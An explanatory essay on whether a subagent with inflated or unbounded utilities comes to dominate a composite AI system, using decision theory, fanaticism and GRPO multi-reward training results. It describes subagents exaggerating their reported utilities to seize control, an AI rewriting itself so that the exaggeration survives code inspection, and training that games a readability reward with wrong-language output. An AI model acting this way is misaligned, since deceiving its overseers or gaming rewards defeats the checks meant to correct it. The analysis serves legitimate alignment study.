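# Whether the Most Extreme-Valued Subagent Comes to Control a Composite AI System

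## What an extreme-valued subagent is, and what it would mean for it to take control

A composite AI system is one whose behaviour results from combining the preferences or outputs of several parts. A part is a subagent if one can describe it as having its own preferences about what the whole system does. The aggregation rule is the procedure that combines the subagents' preferences or outputs into one decision. Companies and states work the same way, with people as the subagents and votes or contracts as the rule. In AI, the parts may be separate programs, separate scores in a training process, or tendencies learned by a single neural network. Some subagents may have much larger numbers attached to their preferences than others, or preferences that can never be satisfied. The question is whether such a subagent ends up deciding what the whole system does.

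Jan Kulveit, in *Hierarchical Agency*, gives the example of an AI in which one part tracks helpfulness to the user and another tracks harmlessness. The AI might refuse every request if the harmlessness part always prevailed, and none if the helpfulness part did. Kulveit also compares such systems to people, some of whom have an "internal dictatorship", in which a few motives suppress the rest, while others look for arrangements that accommodate all their motives. Applied to software, words like "want" and "object" are shorthand for how a part ranks the options.

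### Utility functions and their scale

A utility function assigns a number to each outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent likes better. An agent that follows one picks the option with the highest expected utility, which is the average of the possible outcomes' utilities, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose an agent assigns 0 to no ice cream, 5 to vanilla and 8 to chocolate. It is indifferent between vanilla for certain and a 62.5% chance of chocolate, because 0.625 × 8 = 5. If the numbers are doubled to 0, 10 and 16, it is still indifferent, because 0.625 × 16 = 10. *Utility function*, an explanatory page on the forum LessWrong, points out that halving the numbers or adding 5 to each wouldn't change the agent's behaviour either. Only the relative sizes of the gaps matter, and in this example the step from vanilla to chocolate is always 60% of the step from nothing to vanilla.

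According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, if an agent's preferences over gambles satisfy certain axioms, some utility function represents them, and that function is "unique up to positive affine transformation". This means that multiplying the function by any positive number and adding any constant gives another function that represents the same preferences.

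The scale of a subagent's utility is the size of its units. An agent acting alone never has to settle on a scale, but a group must if its aggregation rule compares one member's utilities with another's. The members' own choices can't determine the scale. An agent with utilities of 0, 5 and 8 makes the same choices alone as one with utilities of 0, 5,000 and 8,000, so those choices don't show whether the second agent cares a thousand times more.

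### Three subagents and one decision

Suppose subagents S1, S2 and S3 share a system that must choose between option A, option B and doing nothing. Their utilities are as follows, where K is S3's scale.

| Option | S1 | S2 | S3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.5K |
| B | 0.1 | 0.1 | K |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |

S1 and S2 like A and get little from B. S3 prefers B but values A half as much, so A looks like the natural compromise. At K = 1, the three subagents use similar scales. At K = 100, S3's numbers are far larger than the others', but S3 on its own would still make the same choices. At either scale, it would give up A for a gamble on B only if the chance of getting B were above 50%.

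Under a simple majority vote, S1 and S2 outvote S3, and the system picks A over B no matter how large K is. The vote uses only the order in which each subagent ranks the options, and K does not affect that order. Other rules, such as the weighted sum that is standard in welfare economics, use the size of the numbers.

### What "extreme" can mean

S3 may have a large K simply because its utilities are inflated, even if its preferences are ordinary. Someone may have chosen units that make the numbers large, training may have happened to produce large outputs, or S3 may exaggerate to sway the result. Dividing its utilities by K removes the inflation without changing any of its choices.

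Baker (2024), in *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism*, calls a utility function bounded if every option's utility lies between two fixed numbers. Many everyday preferences flatten out, meaning that each extra gain adds less utility, though this alone doesn't make them bounded. The LessWrong page notes that most people would take $1,000,000 for certain over a 50% chance of $2,000,010, although the gamble is worth $5 more on average. If the million has utility 1 and the larger sum only 1.2, the gamble has an expected utility of 0.6. By contrast, utility has no ceiling for a risk-neutral agent that values happy days of life linearly, so that each extra day adds as much as the one before. Baker thinks it seems rationally permissible to value such goods that way, so one can't dismiss unbounded utility as a malfunction.

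A subagent is satiable if a limited amount of resources fully satisfies it, and insatiable if it always gains from more. An insatiable subagent can still have bounded utility. For example, if x units of a resource give it a utility of x/(1 + x), every further unit helps, but the total never reaches 1. Rescaling can't make an unbounded function bounded, because even after dividing it by a billion, a large enough prize will still push it past any given number. If S3 had an unbounded utility function, K would grow with what the system could offer instead of staying constant, while S1 and S2 stayed below 1. A subagent that looks moderate in a weak system could then have enormous stakes in a powerful one.

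A subagent can also be extreme about a single option by giving it a hugely negative score. S3 as described does not do this, since it gains from A as well as B, but it would if it scored A at −K.

A subagent's power to block a change is separate from how strongly it opposes the change. *Why Not Subagents?*, by John Wentworth and a co-author, describes two people, John and David, who share a pizza and accept a change of topping only if both prefer it. John's utilities are 1 for anchovy, 2 for mushroom and 3 for pepperoni; David's are 1 for mushroom, 2 for pepperoni and 3 for anchovy. If they have mushroom and someone offers anchovy, John blocks the swap over a difference of one unit. He would have no more power to block it if the difference were a thousand units, because the rule gives each of them a veto however strongly or mildly he objects.

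### Control, as distinct from a large share

A subagent controls the system when the system does what that subagent prefers even when all the others object. For example, if S1 and S2 prefer A, S3 prefers B, and the system chooses B, then S3 controls that decision.

A subagent can have most of the resources without being in control. Suppose the system has a hundred units of computing time, S1 and S2 each need one unit to be fully satisfied, and S3 can always use more. If a rule gives one unit each to S1 and S2 and the other ninety-eight to S3, then S3 has nearly everything, but it has not overridden S1 or S2, both of which have all they need. The rule would not give S3 the last two units even if it wanted them. A subagent can also have control without a large share of the resources. For example, a part of a chatbot that can stop any answer may use very little computation and still determine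 what the chatbot does.

### Fanaticism

Fanaticism means letting a view with very little credence (degree of belief, from 0 to 1) or weight dictate a decision because the stakes are enormous on that view. *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (Szabo, Such and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with a firefighting robot that has time to search only one of two rooms. The right room holds one collapsed person. The left room has an even chance of holding four people, so searching it saves two on average. The robot has 0.99 credence in a utilitarian theory, which scores the left room at −1 and the right at −2. It has 0.01 credence in a duty-based theory, which scores them at −10,000 and −1,000. If the robot weights each score by its credence and adds the results, the left room gets −100.99 and the right gets −11.98, so it chooses the right room even though it has 0.99 credence in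 the theory that favors the left.

Baker likens this to Pascal's Mugging, a thought experiment in which a mugger promises a victim astronomical value in return for a wallet. The victim thinks the promise is almost certainly false, but the promised value is so large that handing over the wallet has the higher expected value. Philosophers disagree about whether following such reasoning is always a mistake. In *Small Probabilities and High Stakes*, Tarsney (2026) argues that rationality permits a range of attitudes to extreme risks and rules out only the most sweeping forms of fanaticism and of its opposite.

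Much like the duty-based theory, S3 with a large K is one party among several, with numbers big enough to outweigh the rest. But Szabo and colleagues assume that all the theories score actions on a common scale, so that −10,000 represents graver stakes than −2. Subagents in a machine aren't guaranteed to share a scale. K may reflect only the unit S3 uses, in which case its size doesn't indicate high stakes and can't even excuse giving way to S3. Szabo and colleagues also argue that one can't simply normalise away the gap between two moral theories, because the gap is part of the theories' content. If S3's numbers are merely inflated by its choice of unit, however, they can be scaled down without losing anything.

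Their formal definition of dominance helps to clarify what a takeover would be. A set of theories is dominant if the overall ranking of actions matches the one the set would give alone and differs from the one the remaining theories would give. S3 is dominant if the three subagents together rank B above A. A theory can also be dominant because it breaks a tie. If two theories with equal credence disagree, a third with a credence of 0.01 may decide between them, and it then meets the definition even though one of the other two agrees with it. Szabo and colleagues do not count that as fanaticism. They call an aggregation rule fanatical if, for any starting set of theories and actions, one can add theories with a small total credence that dominate. On this definition the fault is in the rule, which would let some added extreme view dominate even if all the present ones were moderate.

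### Whether a trained network has subagents at all

Describing a trained network as a set of subagents is a modelling choice. Some researchers doubt that it is useful, because they expect AI systems to have components with different abilities and tendencies, none of them much like an agent. Kulveit considers the description apt if the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance" is useful for both the parts and the whole. Taking this stance means predicting something by attributing beliefs and goals to it. Kulveit admits to having no satisfactory account of what separates a real higher-level agent from a collection of agents that happen to be together.

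*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) takes the doubt further and argues that even a single system is an agent only relative to an observer's commitments. The observer must decide where the system's boundary lies, which variables determine whether it causes its own actions, what counts as pursuing a goal, and what counts as adapting. If the boundary depends on the observer, the number of subagents in a network presumably does too.

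In *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2025) treat an agent as a probability distribution over outcomes. They combine subagents by multiplying their probabilities together, each raised to the power of its subagent's weight, and rescaling the results to sum to one. They prove that one can split any agent whose probabilities are all above zero into any number of distinct subagents. For example, a network that gives two outcomes a probability of 0.5 each is the equal-weight combination of one subagent at 0.8 and 0.2 and another at 0.2 and 0.8. It is also the equal-weight combination of one at 0.99 and 0.01 and another at 0.01 and 0.99. Whether the network's subagents are mild or extreme therefore depends on how one splits it. Lee and colleagues caution that the parts need not match any circuit or persona in a real model.

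However, some evidence suggests that reasoning models contain something like multiple voices. *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (2026) used a language model to identify distinct voices in the written reasoning of two models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, and found much more diversity of personality and expertise than in models without such reasoning. According to *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (2026), a follow-up by the same group, this diversity emerges even when a model is rewarded only for accurate answers. But differing in perspective on a problem is not enough to make these voices subagents, which would also need preferences over what the system does.

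Even real subagents might not stay separate. Suppose John and David both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but can only swap mushroom for anchovy or anchovy for pepperoni, and each vetoes one of the swaps. Wentworth and the co-author, retracting Wentworth's earlier case for subagents, argue that the two should sign a contract in which each gives up his veto with some probability. The probabilities are set so that they get anchovy as often as before, but pepperoni more often and mushroom less, which benefits both. If they signed such contracts wherever both could gain, they would become a single utility maximiser. The argument assumes that both expect the same offers and that bargaining does not break down. Even if it holds, an S3 could still get its way through the terms of the contract.

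The doubts matter least where engineers specify the parts. For example, a developer who trains a model on a helpfulness score and a harmlessness score can compare the two scales directly. The doubts matter most for drives that one network has learned, such as the "shards" of shard theory. Nobody has written those drives down as utility functions, so analysts have to infer any value of K.

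## Adding up the subagents' utilities

The simplest way to combine S1, S2 and S3 is to add their utilities for each option and pick the option with the highest total. Option A scores 1.6 + 0.5K and option B scores 0.2 + K. At K = 1 the totals are 2.1 and 1.2, so the system picks A. B overtakes A once K exceeds 2.8, and at K = 100 the totals are 51.6 and 100.2, so S3 controls the decision.

Adding more moderate subagents only raises the threshold. Each one with S1's utilities adds 0.7 to A's side, while S3 adds 0.5K to B's, so S3 outweighs n of them once K exceeds 1.4n. For example, a single S3 with K above 1,400 would outweigh a thousand moderate subagents.

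Even so, S3 doesn't always get its first choice. Suppose K is 100 and S3 values an option C at 99.5, while the other two value it at 0.9 each. C's total is 101.3, which beats B. As long as S1's and S2's utilities stay between 0 and 1, together they can never lower S3's utility by more than 2 units out of its 100, so they decide the outcome only when S3 is close to indifferent.

### Harsanyi's theorem

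There is a serious argument for adding. In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi proved that a group whose preferences meet three conditions must be maximising a weighted sum of its members' utilities. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, apply the theorem to a person who is unsure which theory of value is correct, but the mathematics is the same for subagents. The conditions are:

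1. Each subagent ranks gambles by expected utility.
2. The composite system also ranks gambles by expected utility.
3. If every subagent finds one gamble at least as good as another, so does the composite. If at least one of them also finds it strictly better, the composite strictly prefers it.

The composite's utility function u then has the form

u = α₁u₁ + α₂u₂ + … + αₙuₙ

where the u's on the right are the subagents' utility functions and the α's are positive weights. (Adding a constant to u would change nothing.)

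A coin toss shows roughly why. A fair toss between A and B gives each subagent an expected utility halfway between its utilities for the two. The composite also ranks gambles by expected utility, so its utility for the toss must lie halfway too. The same holds for a gamble at any odds, so the composite's utility must rise linearly with the subagents' utilities, as a weighted sum does. *Total utilitarianism is fine*, a forum essay by Abhimanyu Pallavi Sudhir, explains this by saying that the composite adopts its subagents' attitudes to risk and adds none of its own.

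The theorem leaves the weights open. S3's preferences don't settle the scale of its utilities, and changing the scale has the same effect as changing the weight. A weight of 1 at K = 1 gives the same decisions as a weight of 0.01 at K = 100. If S1 and S2 each have a weight of 1, the system picks B over A when α₃ × K exceeds 2.8. A composite therefore satisfies the theorem whether S3 controls it or hardly matters. "Equal weights" means nothing until someone has chosen the units, for example by normalising every subagent's utilities to the same range.

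So Harsanyi's result doesn't support adding the subagents' utilities as given. An engineer who does that still implicitly chooses weights without examining them.

### Utility monsters

The philosopher Robert Nozick raised the best-known objection to maximising a sum of utilities in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He imagined a utility monster, a being that gains far more from other people's sacrifices than they lose. Maximising total utility seems to require that everyone "be sacrificed in the monster's maw".

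*A Bestiary of Utility Monsters* (Barta, 2021) recounts Derek Parfit's reply to the utility monster example. The monster's life would have to be millions of times as worth living as the life of anyone we know, and Parfit doubted that we can imagine this even dimly, which weakens the example. Barta answers that a merely possible monster is still a problem for utilitarianism, and that people may one day be able to build one. Parfit's reply is even weaker for subagents, because an engineer can multiply a subagent's reward by a million in one line of code without having to imagine a corresponding life.

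The mathematician Scott Garrabrant has a version with two characters from *Sesame Street*. Cookie Monster gets an enormous amount of utility from every cookie, so a utilitarian should spend nearly everything on cookies for him. Oscar the Grouch hates everything, and his utility ranges from zero to a tiny fraction of one unit. Oscar has little effect on the sum of utilities, but under a rule that maximises the utility of whoever is worst off, he is always the worst off, and nearly everything goes into raising his utility.

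S3 could use Oscar's method too. Under the worst-off rule at K = 1, A's lowest utility is 0.5 and B's is 0.1, so the system picks A. At K = 0.1, A's lowest utility is S3's 0.05 and B's is still 0.1, so the system picks B, as it does for any K below 0.2. A subagent gains influence from large utilities under addition but from small ones under the worst-off rule, so whether inflated values are dangerous depends on the aggregation rule.

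Barta also distinguishes utility monsters by how their utility grows, which matters as much as how large it is. Suppose S1, S2 and S3 share a hundred units of computing time. S1 and S2 have diminishing returns. Each gets a utility of ln(1 + x) from x units, so their marginal utility starts at 1 per unit and falls as they receive more. S3 gets a constant amount of utility from every unit. If that constant is 1 or more, maximizing the sum of the three utilities means giving S3 all hundred units. Barta calls a subagent like S3 a universal utility monster.

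If S3 gets only 0.1 per unit, maximizing the sum gives the first units to S1 and S2. They receive 9 units each, after which another unit would be worth less than 0.1 to them, and S3 gets the remaining 82. If the system grows to a thousand units, S1 and S2 still have 9 each, though both would like more, and S3 has 982. An insatiable subagent that gets little utility from each unit can therefore end up with nearly everything because the system grows.

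A satiable monster is much less troubling. Barta gives the example of a race of giants who get twice as much nutrition from a pound of food as a race of miniature people do, but who also get full, so enough food would satisfy everyone. Barta sees nothing wrong with serving the giants first, just as a dying patient should see a doctor before someone with a minor injury. Barta argues that nobody can have a duty to supply infinite goods to an insatiable monster, but concedes that one can redefine the monster as a being that must get all the goods there are. A finite budget of computing time would not protect against a monster defined that way.

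### Alice, Bob and the cakes

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher and Lee and Kondor's co-author, has a simpler objection to weighted sums that applies even without a monster. Alice and Bob, who each value cake linearly, want to merge into a single agent that maximises a weighted sum of their utilities. If one of them has a higher weight, the merged agent gives that person every cake, because each cake adds more to the total there. If the weights are equal, the merged agent is indifferent between all the ways of dividing the cakes, and the slightest incentive could lead it to give them all to one person.

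If Alice's utility has a weight of 1.01 and Bob's has a weight of 1, Alice gets all ten cakes. If Alice's weight falls to 0.99, Bob gets them all. No weights make a five-five split the unique best choice. Tossing a coin for the cakes would be fair, but an expected utility maximiser can't prefer a coin toss to both of its possible results. The loser would also have a strong motive to back out afterwards.

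Ngo concludes that once Alice and Bob have merged, nothing protects their individual interests. They might have wanted the merged agent to value fairness between them, but a weighted average of their utilities can't represent that. Garrabrant goes further and rejects the independence axiom of expected utility theory, under which mixing each of two gambles with the same third gamble shouldn't change which one an agent prefers. He thinks rational agents should be able to commit to fairness in advance even if this violates the axiom.

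### Why exaggeration pays

Ngo's other complaint concerns information. In general, one can learn another agent's utilities only by asking, and the agent can lie.

Suppose S3's true K is 1. If all three subagents report honestly, the system picks A and S3 gets 0.5. If S3 multiplies its reported utilities by 3, the totals become 3.1 for A and 3.2 for B, so the system picks B and S3 gets 1. S3's other choices would not expose the lie. S1 can respond by multiplying its own utilities by 10, which switches the choice back to A, and S3 can then multiply by 20 to switch it back to B. Without a ceiling on reports, a subagent can always win by reporting larger numbers, and one that stays honest loses its influence.

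A weighted sum of reported utilities isn't incentive-compatible, because a subagent can do better by misreporting its preferences. Ngo would replace it with incentive-compatible procedures, such as auctions in which subagents bid for control.

The argument applies only to subagents that can adjust their reports in response to the rule. It does not apply to a fixed scoring function, though that function's numbers may be badly scaled for other reasons.

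### Replies in defence of the weighted sum

Several readers defended the weighted sum in the comments under Ngo's post. One objected that the cake example doesn't take linear utility seriously. If Alice really values cakes linearly, she will happily accept slightly more than twice as many cakes in half of all cases and none in the other half. She and Bob should therefore build an agent that gives all the cake to whichever of them turns out to be cheaper to supply. Suppose each is equally likely to be the cheaper one, and their budget buys twelve cakes for that person or ten for the other. Splitting the budget gives each of them six or five cakes, 5.5 on average. Under the all-or-nothing deal, each gets twelve cakes half of the time, an average of 6, so Bob had good reason to accept the risk of getting none.

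*Total utilitarianism is fine* makes the same point about fairness. People who find the result unfair are picturing real people, for whom each additional cake is worth less than the last. An agent with linear utility values a 50% chance of getting all the cake as much as a guaranteed half, so it has no preference for the safe compromise that critics of the result favor. If Alice and Bob do care about a fair split, the utility functions assigned to them are wrong.

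A second reply, from the pseudonymous commenter cousin it, concerns the Pareto frontier, the set of outcomes in which no subagent can gain unless another loses. Two merging AIs should want an outcome on the frontier, since otherwise a different merger would be better for both. According to cousin it, the mergers that achieve this are the ones that produce an expected utility maximiser. The AIs would bargain over which point on the frontier to choose.

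The shape of the frontier then decides whether the result is a compromise. The frontier can be drawn as a line on a graph with Alice's utility on one axis and Bob's on the other. Outcomes with the same weighted sum lie on a straight line whose slope depends on the weights, and the best outcome is where the highest such line touches the frontier. When Alice and Bob value cake linearly, the frontier is straight, so a small change of weights can move the best point from one end to the other. When both have diminishing returns, the frontier bulges outwards and the best point slides gradually along it. The commenter cousin it expected realistic agents to have curved frontiers and thought that only a flat stretch would call for a coin toss. Sudhir disagreed about the coin toss, because the merged agent can be indifferent between outcomes on a flat stretch. But that is the third of Ngo's options,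 which Ngo considers too fragile.

Diminishing returns guarantee less than they seem to. Suppose all three subagents have diminishing returns from computing time. S1 and S2 each get ln(1 + x) utility from x units, and S3 gets K times as much utility from the same amount. Maximizing the sum of their utilities divides a hundred units as follows.

| K | S1 | S2 | S3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33.3 | 33.3 | 33.3 |
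| 10 | 7.6 | 7.6 | 84.8 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 99.98 |

The frontier is curved, so the division changes smoothly, but inflation still moves it almost all the way to S3's end.

Weighting the utilities can prevent this. The commenter who defended all-or-nothing deals also pointed out that agents in unequal positions can negotiate different weights and still add their utilities. If everyone knows that S3's numbers are a hundred times too large, a weight of 0.01 cancels the inflation exactly and restores the equal split. This works for any scale that is known and fixed, but it fails if S3 can raise K after the parties have set the weights, or if nobody can tell what K is.

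### Deception and broken deals

Ngo accepted the points about linear utility but replied that the deal fails as soon as the bargaining is slightly less than ideal. Each agent has a reason to deceive the other, and even itself, about how hard it is to provide that agent with cake. An agent that discovers it will get no more cake has a reason to leave. Outsiders can also interfere. If one of Alice's friends offers the pair cheap pies on condition that Alice eats them, it is unclear whether Bob's resources should go towards feeding Alice.

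Reading each other's source code might not prevent exaggeration. When another commenter suggested that the two AIs jointly build their successor and check its code, Ngo replied that an agent could rewrite itself to make its exaggeration true. For example, an AI that says it gets very angry without cake could make itself do so, and then pass the inspection. The commenter then suggested looking for each side's original utility function, perhaps in records of how it was trained. Developers of a composite system are in a much better position to do that than two rival AIs.

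Sudhir thinks this line of criticism confuses outcomes with mechanisms. A weighted sum describes which outcome is best, and nobody proposes to reach that outcome by asking everyone for their utilities. Markets can reach it without asking if competition is perfect, there are no transaction costs and everyone has equal information. He treats frictions inside a coalition as a measure of how far it is from being a single agent.

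That seems right as a matter of definition, but control depends on the mechanism. In reply to the Pareto argument, Ngo observed that it would be efficient for one partner to act as a dictator who takes full account of the other's utility. The other partner would refuse, because nothing would make the dictator keep doing so once it had power. He says countries put up with the inefficiency of democratic competition for the same reason. Similarly, a weighted sum protects S1 only while whatever computes the sum keeps S1's term in it.

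### Whether rule by the highest stakes is a failure

A large K can come from arbitrary units or a lie, but it can also be accurate. Suppose a chatbot has one part that scores answers for potential harm and two that score them for helpfulness and style. A user asks how to make a nerve agent. The helpfulness and style parts each give a good answer 0.8, and the harm part gives it −100. The harm part should overrule the other two, and the developer who added it presumably wanted it to. A rule that never let one subagent overrule the rest would also be dangerous.

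Beckstead and Thomas show that every view of how far large stakes should guide choices between gambles has unwelcome consequences. They imagine someone on their deathbed with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives ten years with a probability of 0.999, then for one that gives a hundred years with a probability of 0.999², and so on. Each trade multiplies the prize by ten and cuts its probability by a tenth of a percent. After 50,000 trades, the ticket offers 10⁵⁰'⁰⁰⁰ years, with a chance of less than one in 10²¹. Each trade seems like an improvement, but together they exchange a certain year of life for almost certain death that night.

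Every theory of how good gambles are must therefore have one of three unattractive features. However good a sure thing is, a reckless theory ranks a tiny chance of some large enough finite prize above it. This is nearly the same as what the philosopher Hayden Wilkinson calls fanaticism. Under a timid theory, an arbitrarily large increase in a prize sometimes doesn't make up for a slight drop in its probability. Under the remaining theories, X can be better than Y and Y better than Z without X being better than Z. An agent that maximises expected utility is reckless about gains if its utility has no upper bound, and timid about them if it has one.

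Timidity is harder to accept in particular cases than in the abstract. Suppose a rescue has a 10% chance of saving 1,000 lives. Now change it so that, when it succeeds, it saves 10,000 lives 99% of the time and 999 lives the other 1%. Repeat the change, each time multiplying the larger number of lives by ten and reducing the smaller by one. After a thousand steps, the smaller number is zero, and there is a 9.9% chance of saving 10¹⁰⁰³ lives. A timid theory can hold that this is no better than the original rescue, although every step looked like a clear improvement.

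Recklessness also has problems. Beckstead and Thomas argue that, given weak further assumptions, a reckless agent must prefer any chance of an infinite prize, however small, to any finite prize. They imagine a civilisation that could build a utopia but spends nearly all its resources searching for infinite value, even though it is almost sure that infinite value is impossible. It continues as long as it can't completely rule out success.

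Wilkinson accepts fanaticism because he thinks the alternatives are worse. According to a summary of his *In Defence of Fanaticism*, someone who rejects it has two options. One is to discount large prizes by more than their low probability warrants, so that multiplying all the prizes in two gambles by the same number can change how the gambles compare. The other is to hold that, at some probability, a tiny drop matters so much that no prize just below that probability can beat even a trivial prize just above it. Tarsney's middle way, according to a summary of his *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, relies on incomplete preferences, which are neither fanatical nor anti-fanatical. But a composite system still has to act, so if its preferences were incomplete, it would need some other rule for choosing.

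### From small probabilities to small weights

The mathematical part of the dispute carries over to subagents in full. Beckstead and Thomas prove, using Harsanyi's theorem, that if a person gives any credence to a reckless theory and meets the theorem's conditions, their own preferences must be reckless. One unbounded term with a positive weight makes the whole sum unbounded. So if S1 and S2 are bounded and S3 isn't, giving S3 a small weight only raises the value of K at which it prevails. With a weight of one millionth, S3 gets B chosen over A once K passes 2.8 million, and if K grows with what the system can offer, a powerful enough system will pass that threshold. Avoiding this result requires bounding S3's utility or giving up one of Harsanyi's conditions. Beckstead and Thomas say that one could reasonably take the result as an objection to using expected utility theory for moral uncertainty.

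The arguments for accepting fanaticism apply less well to subagents, which may have no common scale of value. Wilkinson compares a small prize with a large one on a single scale and objects that his opponents treat large prizes inconsistently. If S3's K has risen from 1 to 100 only because someone changed its units, consistency requires the decision to stay the same, but adding up the utilities changes it.

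The trade with the devil also differs because the person who gives up a year is the one who might win the prize. When the system picks B, S1 gives up most of what it wanted and S3 gets the gain. Alice and Bob could both agree to all-or-nothing deals because each had an even chance of winning. S1 has no reason to agree to an unweighted sum with S3, because its utilities are always the smaller ones and it would never win.

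One popular way to avoid fanaticism is to ignore probabilities below some threshold, and the matching rule for subagents would ignore any whose weight is very small. Beckstead and Thomas show that the simple version of the probability rule fails, because one can divide any outcome into many slightly different ones, each too improbable to count. The subagent rule has the same problem, because an analyst could erase the influence of a subagent with a weight of 0.2 by redescribing it as a hundred subagents with weights of 0.002, without changing anything in the machine. Lee and colleagues' proof shows how freely one can redraw such divisions.

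Bounding the utilities is more promising, and one objection to it is much weaker here. If value has an upper limit, the worth of helping people on Earth may depend on how well things have gone in distant galaxies, which Beckstead and Thomas find absurd. But a robot's drive to recharge should depend on how full its battery already is. Bounding is a more serious problem for a subagent that guards against harm. Suppose it scores x deaths at −100x/(1,000 + x), which never falls below −100. A million deaths then score about −99.9 and a billion about −99.9999. The difference is roughly 0.1, so a gain of 0.8 for S1 would be enough to make the system choose a billion deaths over a million.

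## A language model trained on several rewards at once

Developers also add up scores when they train a language model to do several things at once. In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, a reward function scores each one, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. A chatbot should be correct, but it may also need to be brief, safe and properly formatted, so developers often write a reward for each goal and train on a weighted sum. Most general-purpose models have to balance goals in this way, according to *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026). For example, Kimi k1.5's developers gave the model a separate, weighted reward for length. All such methods have to keep one reward from dominating the gradient, the direction in which training changes the model.

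### How GRPO turns rewards into a training signal

Researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) in 2024, and it is now one of the most widely used training methods. It works as follows for each prompt:

1. The model writes a group of answers, often between four and sixteen.
2. Each reward function scores every answer, and GRPO adds up the scores each answer receives.
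3. GRPO subtracts the group's average total from each answer's total.
4. It divides the result by the standard deviation of the totals, a measure of how spread out they are.

In symbols, if R is an answer's total reward, then

A = (R − mean(R)) / std(R)

where A is the answer's advantage. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative one less likely, and larger advantages have more effect.

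Suppose a model writes four translations of a sentence and gets one reward for accuracy and another for readability.

| Translation | Accuracy | Readability | Total | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 1.10 | −1.54 |
| 2 | 0.68 | 0.60 | 1.28 | −0.08 |
| 3 | 0.64 | 0.70 | 1.34 | 0.40 |
| 4 | 0.54 | 0.90 | 1.44 | 1.21 |

Training pushes the model towards translation 4, the least accurate, and away from translation 1, the most accurate. Readability determines how the translations rank because its scores are about three times as spread out as the accuracy scores, even though both rewards run from 0 to 1 and have almost equal averages.

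A reward's influence depends on how much it varies within the group, not on its average size. A reward that gave every answer 1,000 would cancel out in step 3. A large K still helps S3, because multiplying its scores by 100 also multiplies their spread by 100. Step 4 can't correct this, because it divides all the totals by the same number after GRPO has added the rewards together.

### How closely the signal follows each reward

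Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, worked out the correlation between each reward and the advantage. A correlation of 1 means that the two rise and fall in step, and a correlation of 0 means that they have no linear relationship. Their Theorem 1 states that, for a very large group of answers,

Corr(Rᵢ, A) = (σᵢ² + Xᵢ) / (σσᵢ)

Here σᵢ is the standard deviation of reward i, σ is the standard deviation of the total, and Xᵢ is the sum of reward i's covariances with the other rewards. A covariance is positive if two rewards tend to rise together and negative if one tends to fall as the other rises. If the rewards are independent, Xᵢ is zero and the formula reduces to σᵢ/σ.

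If two independent rewards have standard deviations of 1 and 5, their variances, which are the squares of the standard deviations, add up to 26, so the standard deviation of their sum, σ, is about 5.10. The rewards' correlations with the sum are 1/5.10, or about 0.20, and 5/5.10, or about 0.98. When Ichihara and colleagues simulated such a pair, the advantage depended almost entirely on the reward with the larger standard deviation.

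The smaller reward does even worse if the two conflict. If the correlation between them is −0.5, the smaller reward's correlation with the advantage is −0.33, so training tends to push it down. If S1, S2 and S3 were independent rewards with standard deviations of 1, 1 and K, each would have a correlation of 0.58 with the advantage at K = 1. At K = 100, S3's correlation would be 0.9999 and the other two would each have a correlation of 0.01.

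### Slot machines and translations

Ichihara and colleagues first tested GRPO on a multi-armed bandit, a simple problem in which an agent repeatedly chooses among slot-machine arms and learns which pay best. Each of the 50 arms had a fixed average payoff. The three rewards were this payoff plus random noise, with a standard deviation of 10 for the first, 1 for the second and 0.1 for the third. The researchers also subtracted a tenth of the first reward from the second so that the two would conflict. They trained a small neural network that sampled eight arms at a time for 5,000 steps, and repeated the experiment with five random seeds.

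GRPO learned the second and third rewards slowly or not at all, but all three rewards favour the same arms on average. The noisiest reward was therefore masking more precise measures of the same payoff, which is a milder failure than overriding subagents with different goals.

The two rewards in the translation experiment conflicted. The researchers trained three language models, each with about three billion parameters, to translate English into Japanese. One reward, BLEURT, scored accuracy, and the other, jReadability, scored how easy the Japanese was to read. A separate model, GPT-4o-mini, then compared the trained models' translations with those produced before this training. The table also includes MO-GRPO, the researchers' own method, which normalises each reward separately.

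| Model | Training | Accuracy | Readability | Win rate against untrained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | None | 0.65 | 0.67 | 50% |
| Llama | GRPO | 0.60 | 0.90 | 35.6% |
| Llama | MO-GRPO | 0.66 | 0.69 | 68.8% |
| Sarashina | None | 0.66 | 0.70 | 50% |
| Sarashina | GRPO | 0.62 | 0.86 | 66.0% |
| Sarashina | MO-GRPO | 0.69 | 0.76 | 76.8% |
| Qwen | None | 0.67 | 0.66 | 50% |
| Qwen | GRPO | 0.65 | 0.74 | 53.0% |
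| Qwen | MO-GRPO | 0.67 | 0.67 | 88.8% |

GRPO raised readability and lowered accuracy in all three models. The problem was worst in Llama, which in one example returned a simplified English sentence instead of Japanese. The sentence scored 0.99 for readability and 0.57 for accuracy. Sampling more answers made the problem worse. As the group grew from two answers to six, Sarashina's readability rose from 0.77 to 0.87 and its accuracy fell from 0.67 to 0.64.

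Domination was only part of the problem. The readability score also gave high marks to text in the wrong language. In a similar experiment with Chinese, GRPO increased the share of Llama's outputs that weren't in Chinese from 14.7% to 68.7%. Ichihara and colleagues then added a large penalty for such outputs to the readability reward. The share dropped to 1.2%, and GRPO's win rate rose from 33.2% to 71.5%, close to the 74.0% that MO-GRPO achieved with the same penalty. The dominant reward did much less damage once it stopped favoring text in the wrong language.

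The effect was also weaker in larger models. Qwen2.5-7B became slightly more readable under GRPO without losing accuracy, while Llama3-8B lost only 0.02.

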